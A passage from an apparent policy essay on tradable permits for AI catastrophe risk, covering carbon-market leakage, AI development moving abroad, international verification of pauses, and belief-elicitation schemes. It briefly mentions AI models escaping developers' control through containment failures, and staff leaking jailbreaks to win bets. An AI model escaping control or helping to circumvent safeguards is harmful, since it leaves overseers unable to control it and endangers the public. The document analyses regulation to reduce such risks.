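*Cap-and-trade, clean energy, and negative leakage* (Stump, 2025) estimates that RGGI cut emissions in its own states by 8.8 million tons, while emissions in Pennsylvania and Ohio rose by 4.5 million. About half of the reduction therefore leaked, leaving a net cut of 4.3 million tons. The early version had put the leaked share at a quarter to a third, so the estimate is fairly rough. Total emissions still fell partly because gas replaced coal. If the neighbouring states had burned more coal instead, total emissions could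 have risen.

### Charging for imports

California tries to prevent leakage by requiring permits for the emissions from generating imported electricity, which supplied about a third of the state's consumption in 2016. Whoever owns the power when it first reaches the state must surrender the permits, unless the power comes from a place whose carbon market is linked to California's, according to Legal Pathways to Deep Decarbonization.

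Importers can meet this duty without changing what any power station does, a practice called resource shuffling. If California buys from a coal plant in Utah and a city in Oregon buys from a dam, the two buyers can swap contracts. California's recorded emissions then fall, but the plant and the dam run exactly as before. Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2022), in *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection*, simulated the western power grid and predicted leakage of 96% in 2013 and 83% in 2016. Their estimates from actual plant data are much less precise, ranging from 41% to 218% for 2013 and from 17% to 177% for 2016.

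The California Air Resources Board (CARB) bans resource shuffling but exempts some short-term trades and purchases of renewable power. CARB's 2020 *Review of Potential for Resource Shuffling in the Electricity Sector* reports no evidence of the practice. It notes that emissions fell across the western grid and that two thirds of the coal capacity once contracted to California had closed. These changes are weak evidence against shuffling, because cheap gas and renewables were reducing emissions anyway. CARB also acknowledges separate leakage through a regional power market whose accounting missed some emissions until late 2018.

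The European Union's carbon border charge took full effect on January 1, 2026. It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*. Importers must buy a certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in making these goods, at a price based on the EU's own allowances. *EU carbon border levy certificate price confirmed for first quarter of 2026* (Stone, 2026) put the price for that quarter at €75.36. Certificates go on sale in February 2027 (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

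An importer who can't document a product's emissions has to use a default figure. ICAP's *EU CBAM enters compliance phase and outlines path ahead* explains that the EU adds 10% to most of these figures for 2026, rising to 30% from 2028, to encourage importers to supply real data. The Commission has also proposed adding 180 products made largely of steel or aluminium, because a manufacturer could otherwise avoid the charge by importing finished goods instead of metal.

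### Thirty per cent, or more than a hundred

The leakage rate is the rise in risk outside the cap divided by the cut inside it. Suppose the cap cuts the three AI developers' risk by 300 units, from 600 to 300, and risk abroad rises by 90 units as a result. The leakage rate is 90/300, or 30%, and the net cut is 210 units.

The figure of 90 units is based on the assumption that foreign developers do the displaced work as safely as A, B and C would have. The table, which again uses invented figures, shows what happens if they don't.

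| Danger of the displaced work, compared with doing it at home | Rise abroad | Leakage | Change in world risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 45 | 15% | −255 |
| The same | 90 | 30% | −210 |
| Twice | 180 | 60% | −120 |
| Four times | 360 | 120% | +60 |

In the last row, the developers spend $2.25 billion on abatement, yet the world becomes more dangerous. RGGI resembled the first row, since the replacement power came from a cleaner fuel. AI development that moves abroad could easily be more dangerous than the development it replaces, because foreign developers outside the cap have less reason to pay for safeguards.

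Even 30% leakage would raise the best ceiling from 300 units to 390. Each unit removed at home would remove only 0.7 units worldwide, so if removing a unit worldwide is worth $15 million, removing one at home is worth $10.5 million.

But leakage also depends on how a developer cuts its risk. A filter that blocks requests for help with pathogens drives few honest customers to a foreign rival, whereas delaying a model by a year might drive away many. Under a permit system, both earn the same reward for the same cut in risk. If most of the leakage comes from delays, the regulator would do better to give less credit for delays than to raise the overall ceiling.

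### How AI work could move

Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on data centres' electricity or water could push companies to move their computing abroad. A permit law can largely prevent this by charging a company for everything it does, wherever its computers are. B would then save nothing by training a model overseas. Its work would escape the charge only if B moved the whole company abroad or its researchers left to join a foreign one. Staff are harder to keep in the country than data centres, and they take what they know with them, but nobody can yet say how many would leave.

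Existing rivals are probably a bigger problem. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. The second figure is larger because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training their models on the outputs of American ones and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

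American restraint would therefore also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy or steal. Stump calls it negative leakage when a cap reduces emissions beyond its borders, and this would be the AI equivalent. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so racing ahead might give China the most powerful models almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead.

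Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less left to learn. Let u be the ratio of learning from the leader to own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower had been keeping pace until then,

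catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

A six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time give a ratio of 2, which makes u about 3.9. About 80% of the follower's progress then comes from the leader. The share would be 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead. Gan derives these percentages from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so they aren't independent evidence for its argument.

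Open-weight models make catching up more dangerous. If a foreign developer publishes the weights of a model that matches one B has withheld, people in B's own country can run it without safeguards. On the AI Futures Project's figures, this could happen less than a year after B stopped. Withholding a model would then give people time to prepare defences, but would not permanently remove the risk.

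### A domestic ceiling that raises global risk

Gan also finds a case in which leakage is far above 100%. When both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. If the foreign rival is ignored, a monthly risk ceiling in the leading country cuts the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But with the follower still racing, the global chance rises from 80% to 97%. Converted to hazards, the leader removes about 0.34 and the follower adds about 2.2, so leakage is over 500%.

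The ceiling does this because it slows the leader mainly near the end, when its models are most capable. The follower then nearly catches up and runs very powerful models of its own, but its safety research is only half as productive as the leader's. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months at the start and spends the time on safety research, the global chance of catastrophe falls to 29%.

This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's view that slowing down late is best, because the danger is greatest then and the models can help with safety research. The project concedes that slowing down earlier may be better if rivals can easily steal or copy models. An annual permit ceiling would probably have the same flaw as Gan's monthly one, since permits would be scarcest when the strongest models arrived.

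However, the result depends on assuming that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either finishes developing top-level AI, for instance because the winner stops the other. Delaying the leader then gives the follower more time to cause a catastrophe. If the follower instead continues after the leader finishes, domestic restraint achieves little unless the follower becomes safer too. The chance of catastrophe is then about 99% with or without the ceiling, and even the early pause lowers it only to 94%.

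### Requiring permits for foreign models

A country with a cap could copy the carbon rules and require permits for any foreign model sold there. Suppose a foreign developer, D, imposes 100 units of risk and makes a tenth of its sales in the capped country. If D owes permits for all 100 units, it pays $1.5 billion a year, and it will leave the market if it earns less than that there. If D owes permits in proportion to its sales there, it needs only 10 and is more likely to stay, but removing a unit of risk saves it only $1.5 million, compared with $15 million for A, B and C.

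D could also do a version of resource shuffling, selling a heavily safeguarded model in the capped country and a more dangerous one everywhere else. Or it could supply its model to a foreign software company that sells finished products in the capped country, much as a manufacturer can avoid the EU's charge on steel by importing goods made from steel. The law would have to cover products that rely on a foreign model as well as the model itself.

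The EU's default figures would be worth copying. The regulator could give D's model a deliberately high risk rating until D let assessors examine it. This would work on a developer that valued the market enough to cooperate.

But a rule about sales doesn't cover a dangerous model that its developer never sells in the capped country. The EU's charge has the same limit, since a foreign steel mill pays nothing on steel it sells at home. D might keep its strongest model for its own research, or supply it only to its own government. If D lost control of that model, the harm could still cross borders. If 60 of the 90 extra units abroad came from such models, leakage would be at least 20% even if the border rule worked perfectly.

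Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, instead proposes controlling what foreign developers buy. Only countries whose AI rules an international agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. This could affect even a model that nobody sells, and it is more practical than it sounds because many steps in making these chips each depend on one to three companies. It would work less well if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or if an excluded country learned to make its own.

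In Gan's model, protecting ideas helps more than restricting chips. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises that to 14.9. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 24% with slower research growth and to 18% with slower learning. Gan doesn't estimate what either measure would cost. A permit market could encourage better security by including the danger from stolen models in each developer's rating.

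### Linking two markets

The more complete solution is for other countries to adopt caps too, and perhaps to accept each other's permits. Suppose country X has the three developers and the 300-unit ceiling, and country Y has three identical developers but a 500-unit ceiling. Permits cost $15 million in X and $5 million in Y. If the countries link their markets, the price settles at $10 million and each country's developers impose 400 units. Total risk stays at 800 units, but the combined cost of abatement falls from $2.5 billion to $2 billion.

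Developers in X would pay developers in Y $1 billion a year for 100 permits, which could be hard to defend politically if Y were a strategic rival. Carbon markets also send money across borders. Resources for the Future's *The Prospects for Pennsylvania as a RGGI Member* estimated that joining RGGI would earn the state $101 million to $148 million from auctions in 2030, and that power companies in other member states would pay 71% of it.

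Linking also makes X depend on Y's assessors. If they credited Y's developers with 100 units of cuts that never happened, X's developers would buy the spare permits and world risk would rise to 900 units. Y might also leave the linked market. California linked its carbon market with Québec's in 2014 and Ontario's in January 2018, but Ontario abruptly scrapped its system midway through that year, according to IETA (2025), a trade association. If Y did the same after selling its permits, its developers could go back to 600 units a year while X's developers still held permits for 400. X could protect itself by accepting a foreign permit only after independent assessors had confirmed the seller's cuts for that period.

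### Whether rivals could verify a limit

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies verification as a key difficulty for any international limit, along with whether governments would accept the monitoring it requires. Gan works out how much monitoring would be enough for two countries that agree to pause. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the race. If q is the chance of catching it, cheating stops paying when

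1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5,

which requires q to be at least 32%. Inspectors don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat, but they have to do it before the cheat draws level.

Inspections have to become more intensive during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power, which lets a cheating follower catch up faster. A follower that starts cheating at the beginning needs 12 months to catch up, but one that starts two years later needs only 5.7 months. After 18.9 months, inspections cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. Requiring both countries to do equal safety research extends the 18.9-month limit to 25.5 months.

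Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. Linked permit markets would have the same underlying problem, because a ceiling on assessed risk doesn't stop a country from building data centres, and the more it has, the faster it could break the agreement. Negotiators could respond by also limiting new computing capacity, or by tightening inspections every year.

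Talks between the United States and China are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The American treasury secretary also announced an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that the written statements after the talks didn't include it. The incident channel may be the most useful step so far for a future permit market, because reports of containment failures are among the few things assessors in both countries could compare.

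## Secondary risk markets: what a price says about beliefs

Assessors will usually know less about a model than the developer that built it. A market might reveal some of that extra knowledge, since what developers will pay for a permit depends partly on their beliefs. But the price also depends on several other things, and the regulator may not be able to separate them from those beliefs.

### Making insurers who disagree trade

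*Secondary Risk Markets*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a market meant to reveal what insurers believe. Car accidents are common, so car insurers who charge too little soon lose money and raise their premiums. Insurers who charge too little to cover a rare catastrophe may never face that correction. Anyone who wants to take the risk buys from the cheapest insurer, who may simply be the most optimistic, and a more worried insurer can't profit from being right.

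In the post's example, Alice wants to borrow a camera worth $1,000. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that she will break it, and Carol thinks 9%. Bob would insure Alice for $51, which gives him an expected profit of $1. Carol would pay Bob $51 to receive $1,000 if the camera breaks, since she thinks that bet is worth $90. If Bob and Carol could bet with each other, they might settle at about $70, and the post argues that Alice should pay that price.

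Under the proposal, a regulator estimates the possible damage and requires a bond of twice that amount. Half the bond is reserved for compensating victims. The other half backs bets that pay out if the accident happens, sold at prices spread evenly from 0% to 100% of the payout. If the estimated damage is $1,000, Bob posts $2,000 and offers bets that would pay $10 in total at each percentage point. He thinks the chance of an accident is 5%, so he buys the first $50 of bets himself, priced up to 5%. Carol thinks the chance is 9%, so she buys the next $40 of bets, priced between 5% and 9%, for $2.80. She values them at $3.60 and Bob expects to pay out $2 on them, so each expects to gain 80 cents.

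Anyone can create more bets, and Bob and Carol keep trading until the price settles at around 7%. If Alice's contract follows the market price, she pays $70. She will use the camera if doing so is worth $80 to her, but not if it is worth $60, even though Bob alone would have insured her for less than $60. Over many such bets, people who predict well gain money from people who predict badly.

Commenters pointed out that Bob and Carol's bet needn't change what Alice pays, and that Bob could buy all the bets himself. One commenter suggested making Bob offer other insurers at least as much cover as he sells Alice, on the same terms. The same commenter noted that Carol now earns $40 if the camera breaks. A similar bet on an AI catastrophe would reward sabotage.

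B's insurer would also have to post an enormous bond, $3 trillion at the running example's figure of $1.5 trillion for a catastrophe. Suppose it accepts B's rating of 125 units, or 0.125%, and another insurer thinks the risk is three times as high. Only 0.25% of the bets have prices between those two estimates, so $1.5 trillion of the bond would be tied up to offer the second insurer $3.75 billion of bets. For risks this small, offering all the bets at prices below 1% would make more sense.

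### Bets that nobody can collect

The post aimed for a market in extinction risks but acknowledges that this isn't one, because people who bet on extinction never get paid. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes the same problem with experts. If a forecaster can collect a reward only when there is no catastrophe, the safest forecast is that there won't be one.

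*Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, another LessWrong post, solves the problem of collecting the money by making AI companies pay people in advance for the risk of killing them. However, someone still has to supply the probability. Commenters objected that there would be no price discovery if a central authority fixed the payments, and the post's author agreed that the idea was underspecified.

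Bets can work for disasters that leave investors and courts in place. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. Investors put up money that they lose if a defined disaster happens, and the developer pays them a yearly fee in return. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and estimate that investors would want 10% to 14%, because the true probability is so uncertain. Reading the fee as a probability would therefore overstate the risk five to seven times. Weak demand for the bonds could mean that the danger is greater than developers had assumed, as Reti and Weil suggest, or that investors are staying away because a disaster would hit their AI shares at the same time.

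*Secondary Risk Markets* also briefly considers cap-and-trade, with permits to train perhaps three AIs a year. It objects that the companies that expected the most profit would outbid those whose models the group thought least likely to fail.

Permits for risk units partly solve this problem. Suppose one model would earn $5 billion and impose 150 units of risk, while another would earn $3 billion and impose 50. The first developer would win an auction for a single training slot. If each developer needed a permit for every unit, the first could afford about $33 million per permit and the second $60 million, so the safer model would have the advantage. But this depends on accurate ratings. If the second model's correct rating were 200 units, its developer could afford only $15 million per permit, and rating it at 50 would lead the market to favour the riskier model.

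### What a permit price is made of

So far, the developers in the running example have weighed each cut in risk only against the price of a permit, without counting their own losses if something goes wrong. A power station's owner can mostly ignore the harm from its sulphur, but an AI developer whose model caused a catastrophe might lose everything it owned.

Removing one more risk unit saves a developer the price of a permit and also lowers its own expected loss. It therefore keeps cutting until the cost of the next cut equals the sum of the two, so the price is

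p = c − kℓ

where c is the cost of removing the last unit and ℓ is the developer's own expected loss from one unit if the assessors are right. The factor k is the risk the developer privately believes in, divided by the assessed risk.

Suppose each of the three developers would lose $500 billion if its own system caused a catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $5 million per risk unit. Meeting the ceiling of 300 units still means removing units at a cost of up to $15 million each, but the developers' own fear of loss now provides part of the incentive.

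| How dangerous developers think a unit is | Own expected loss per unit | Permit price | Assessed risk left | True risk if the developers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As dangerous as the assessors say | $5m | $10m | 300 | 300 |
| Twice as dangerous | $10m | $5m | 300 | 600 |
| Three times | $15m | $0 | 300 | 900 |
| Four times | $20m | $0 | 200 | 800 |

If the developers believe the assessments, the price falls from $15 million to $10 million. If they privately think the risk is three times as high as assessed, the price falls to zero, because they would make every required cut even without a law. The price was also zero in the earlier case where the assessors put the unabated risk at 280 units. A low price can therefore mean either that the models are safe or that their developers think the risk is high.

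A regulator that took the zero price as good news and relaxed its inspections could be making a serious mistake. A price floor is reasonable in either case. With a floor of $5 million, the developers in the third row would cut another 100 units.

When beliefs differ, the price reflects only their weighted average. A's beliefs count for half and B's and C's for a quarter each, because A's cuts respond twice as strongly as theirs to any incentive. A price of $5 million could mean that all three think the risk is twice the assessed level, or that only A disagrees with the assessors and thinks the risk is three times the assessed level. It could also mean that everyone trusts the assessors and abatement costs a third less than expected.

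The regulator could tell these cases apart if it knew what each developer was spending to remove risk. If only A is worried, it removes all 200 of its units, and the last one costs $20 million to remove when a permit costs $5 million. The extra $15 million is the loss A expects from keeping that unit. To infer A's beliefs about the risk, the regulator would also need to know how much A stands to lose. At the official risk figure, a developer worth $2 billion has an expected loss of at most $20,000 per unit, so even if it thought the risk was a hundred times that figure, it would reduce what it would pay for a permit by at most $2 million.

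### When a catastrophe would ruin all three

The formula assumes that the loss falls on the developer responsible. If a catastrophe at any company would destroy all three, as in Gan's model of the race, A gains no safety by removing a unit and selling the permit to C, because C will use the permit and C's unit threatens A just as much as A's own did. If A understands this, it considers only the money, and the price goes back to $15 million even if everyone thinks the risk is three times as high as the assessors say.

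Greater fear could then raise the price. If developers thought each unit was four times as dangerous, each unit would cost every developer $20 million in expected losses. Any developer could gain by buying a permit for $15 million and leaving it unused, although each would prefer that a rival buy it. Lapan and Sikdar (2017), in *Is Trade in Permits Good for the Environment?*, find something similar for countries that trade emission permits. If pollution harms every country equally, wherever it comes from, the permit price equals the damage a country suffers from its own emissions.

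Members of the public might also buy permits to keep developers from using them. If permits sold for $15 million per unit, a charity could remove ten units for about $150 million. Public fear would then raise the price, while a developer's fear of the damage from its own system would lower it. A regulator can't tell whether fear has raised or lowered the price without knowing who is buying and why.

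### Buying before the bad news

Trades may be more informative than prices. Suppose B's staff discover a flaw and expect the assessors to add 100 units to B's unabated risk. At the original price of $15 million, B needs 125 permits. After the revision, the price will be $20 million and B will need 200. If B can buy the extra 75 at the original price, before anyone else knows about the flaw, it saves $375 million.

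Developer B, with 200 permits and a rating of 125 units, is therefore worth inspecting. It might have an innocent reason, such as a new model planned for the autumn, or it might be trying to keep permits from its rivals. If it had found a flaw, the regulator could use the dates of its purchases to help establish when it knew, which matters under a rule that charges developers more for concealing a flaw than for reporting it. The limit of 150 permits per developer suggested earlier would deprive the regulator of much of this evidence. The regulator could instead let developers apply to hold more, provided they explained why.

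With only three developers, B would find it hard to buy quietly. If A is the only seller, it will wonder why B suddenly wants 75 permits, and may refuse to sell until it finds out. B could buy a few at a time or use an intermediary. B's inside information makes its trades informative, but it also makes rivals reluctant to trade with B, so there may be few trades to learn from.

Hoarding also shows only what B expects the *assessors* to conclude. If B thinks its model is extremely dangerous but is sure nobody will find out, it has no reason to buy extra permits.

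Prices for future permits have the same limitation. Suppose next year's permits sell for $20 million and this year's for $15 million. The gap could arise because developers expect the assessors to put next year's unabated risk at 700 units instead of 600, safety work to cost a third more, or the legislature to lower the ceiling to 200 units. If developers can save permits freely, they will buy this year's to use next year until the two prices are nearly equal, and the regulator will have to look for the warning in this year's price.

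As with borrowed permits, the chance that a catastrophe will make next year's permits worthless hardly affects their price. Even if developers believed that chance was 0.9%, it would lower the price of a $15 million permit by only $135,000. Ordinary changes in interest rates or in the chance of repeal would easily hide a difference that small.

*Secondary Risk Markets* ends by recommending bets on short-term questions that people can settle, such as the outcome of a lawsuit. For a permit market, the best questions might be whether a developer will have more than three containment failures this year, or whether its rating will rise by 50% before June. These bets would pay out long before any catastrophe. Developers' employees would be the best-informed bettors, but they could cause a failure or leak a jailbreak to win a bet, so the stakes would have to be small.

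### Rewarding honest reports of costs

Regulators could also pay companies to tell the truth. Before the sulphur programme began, the EPA asked power companies what their cuts would cost, and they overstated it, as Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2019) note in *Tell the Truth or Not?*

In 1977 the economist Evan Kwerel proposed a remedy in which companies report what their cuts would cost. The regulator issues permits up to the point where the reported cost of one more cut equals the harm it would prevent, and promises to buy back unused permits at a price equal to that harm. If companies understate their costs, they get too few permits and the price rises. If they overstate them, they get too many permits, but the buyback price is also higher, which keeps the market price up. Companies that have to buy their permits therefore do best when all the reports are true.

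Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980) point out in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control* that this requires a competitive market, and therefore many companies. A company also has a reason to be honest only if it believes the others will be.

The scheme has a further weakness for AI. The buyback price rises with exaggeration only if each extra unit does more harm than the last, which isn't true of risk units. In the running example, the price would always be $15 million. Developers who exaggerated would lose nothing, and the regulator could get the same result from a $15 million tax without asking anyone about costs.

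If the permits were free, developers would profit greatly from exaggerating their costs. Suppose they claimed that every cut cost twice its true amount. The regulator would issue 450 permits instead of 300. The developers would use 300 and sell back 150 for $2.25 billion, exactly what their safety work costs them. Montero (2006) proves in *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons* that companies with free permits would exaggerate as much as they could. His remedy is the auction with rebates described earlier.

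Requate and colleagues tested that auction on 623 Malaysian students, who played the owners of one, two or three companies. Players exaggerated their needs when permits were free and understated them when they had to pay the full price. With Montero's rebates, they almost always reported truthfully. With two or three companies, however, selling permits at full price worked about as well. These results are encouraging for a market with three developers, but the students already knew the number they had to report, while a developer is often unsure what its own safety work will cost.

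Even honest reports under Kwerel's scheme would not reveal the developers' beliefs about danger. The amount a developer would pay for a permit is already reduced by its own expected loss, so if A asks for few permits, it may have found a cheap safeguard or it may be afraid of its model. The scheme also loses its incentive for honesty if the public can buy permits to reduce pollution, according to *Citizens' demand for permits and Kwerel's incentive compatible mechanism for pollution control*, which proposes a modified version that restores it.

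### Asking for the probability itself

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated risk of disaster. A yearly survey would ask experts, including the developers, to estimate that risk directly. This is a tax rather than a market, but a permit system could use the same survey to rate developers.

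Trout would reward the answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person gives an opinion, predicts how others will answer, and earns a bonus if their opinion turns out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of experts say that B's risk is above 300 units, but the experts predicted, on average, that 20% would. Those who said "above" get the bonus. People who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do, so each expert should expect their honest answer to be more common than predicted.

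A developer's interest in a low rating works against this. If the rating is the average of 100 answers and B answers zero when it believes the figure is 375, its rating falls by 3.75 units, worth about $56 million at $15 million a permit. If only ten experts answered, the same lie would be worth about $560 million. Trout suggests making the reward for honesty much larger, or leaving a developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee. He also suggests ensuring that most respondents are independent and fining collusion.

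Leaving out B's answer about itself is sensible, but B could still profit from lying about its rivals. Under Trout's fee, B gains a competitive advantage if A and C pay more. In a permit market, B could benefit from either higher or lower ratings for A and C, since higher ratings would burden them but also raise the price of the permits B buys. The regulator would do better to base the ratings on other people's answers and use the developers' answers as leads for the assessors to investigate.

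Trout considers the existing evidence consistent with the theory but wants more tests. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind, concludes that governments should not use them yet. Most studies of the Bayesian Truth Serum only told people that honesty would pay, without explaining how. This made answers more accurate, but it tests whether people trust the researcher. Developers with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would work out the actual rules. In one experiment with a simpler method, players quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and people who received a flat fee were more truthful.

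A market can also settle bets without waiting for the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which people give their forecasts in turn and trading may close at random after any of them. The last forecast is then treated as the truth, because whoever made it had seen all the others. Earlier forecasters earn more the further they moved the forecast towards it, and the last few get a flat fee. This would let people bet on extinction and collect their winnings. But the proof that forecasters earn most by being honest requires many informed forecasters who start from the same beliefs and have independent evidence, whereas AI experts start from very different beliefs and read much of the same research.

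Lehmann mentions a simpler principle that could help with ratings, which is that rewards for accuracy still work if the truth comes out only some of the time. A regulator could pick one rating in ten at random, spend several months investigating that model, and pay the original assessors according to how close their rating came to its findings. The assessors would have a reason to be careful with every rating because they wouldn't know which ones the regulator would check. The investigation wouldn't reveal the true probability of catastrophe either, but it could find flaws that a routine assessment had missed, and assessors who let B's staff talk them into a low rating would put their own pay at risk.
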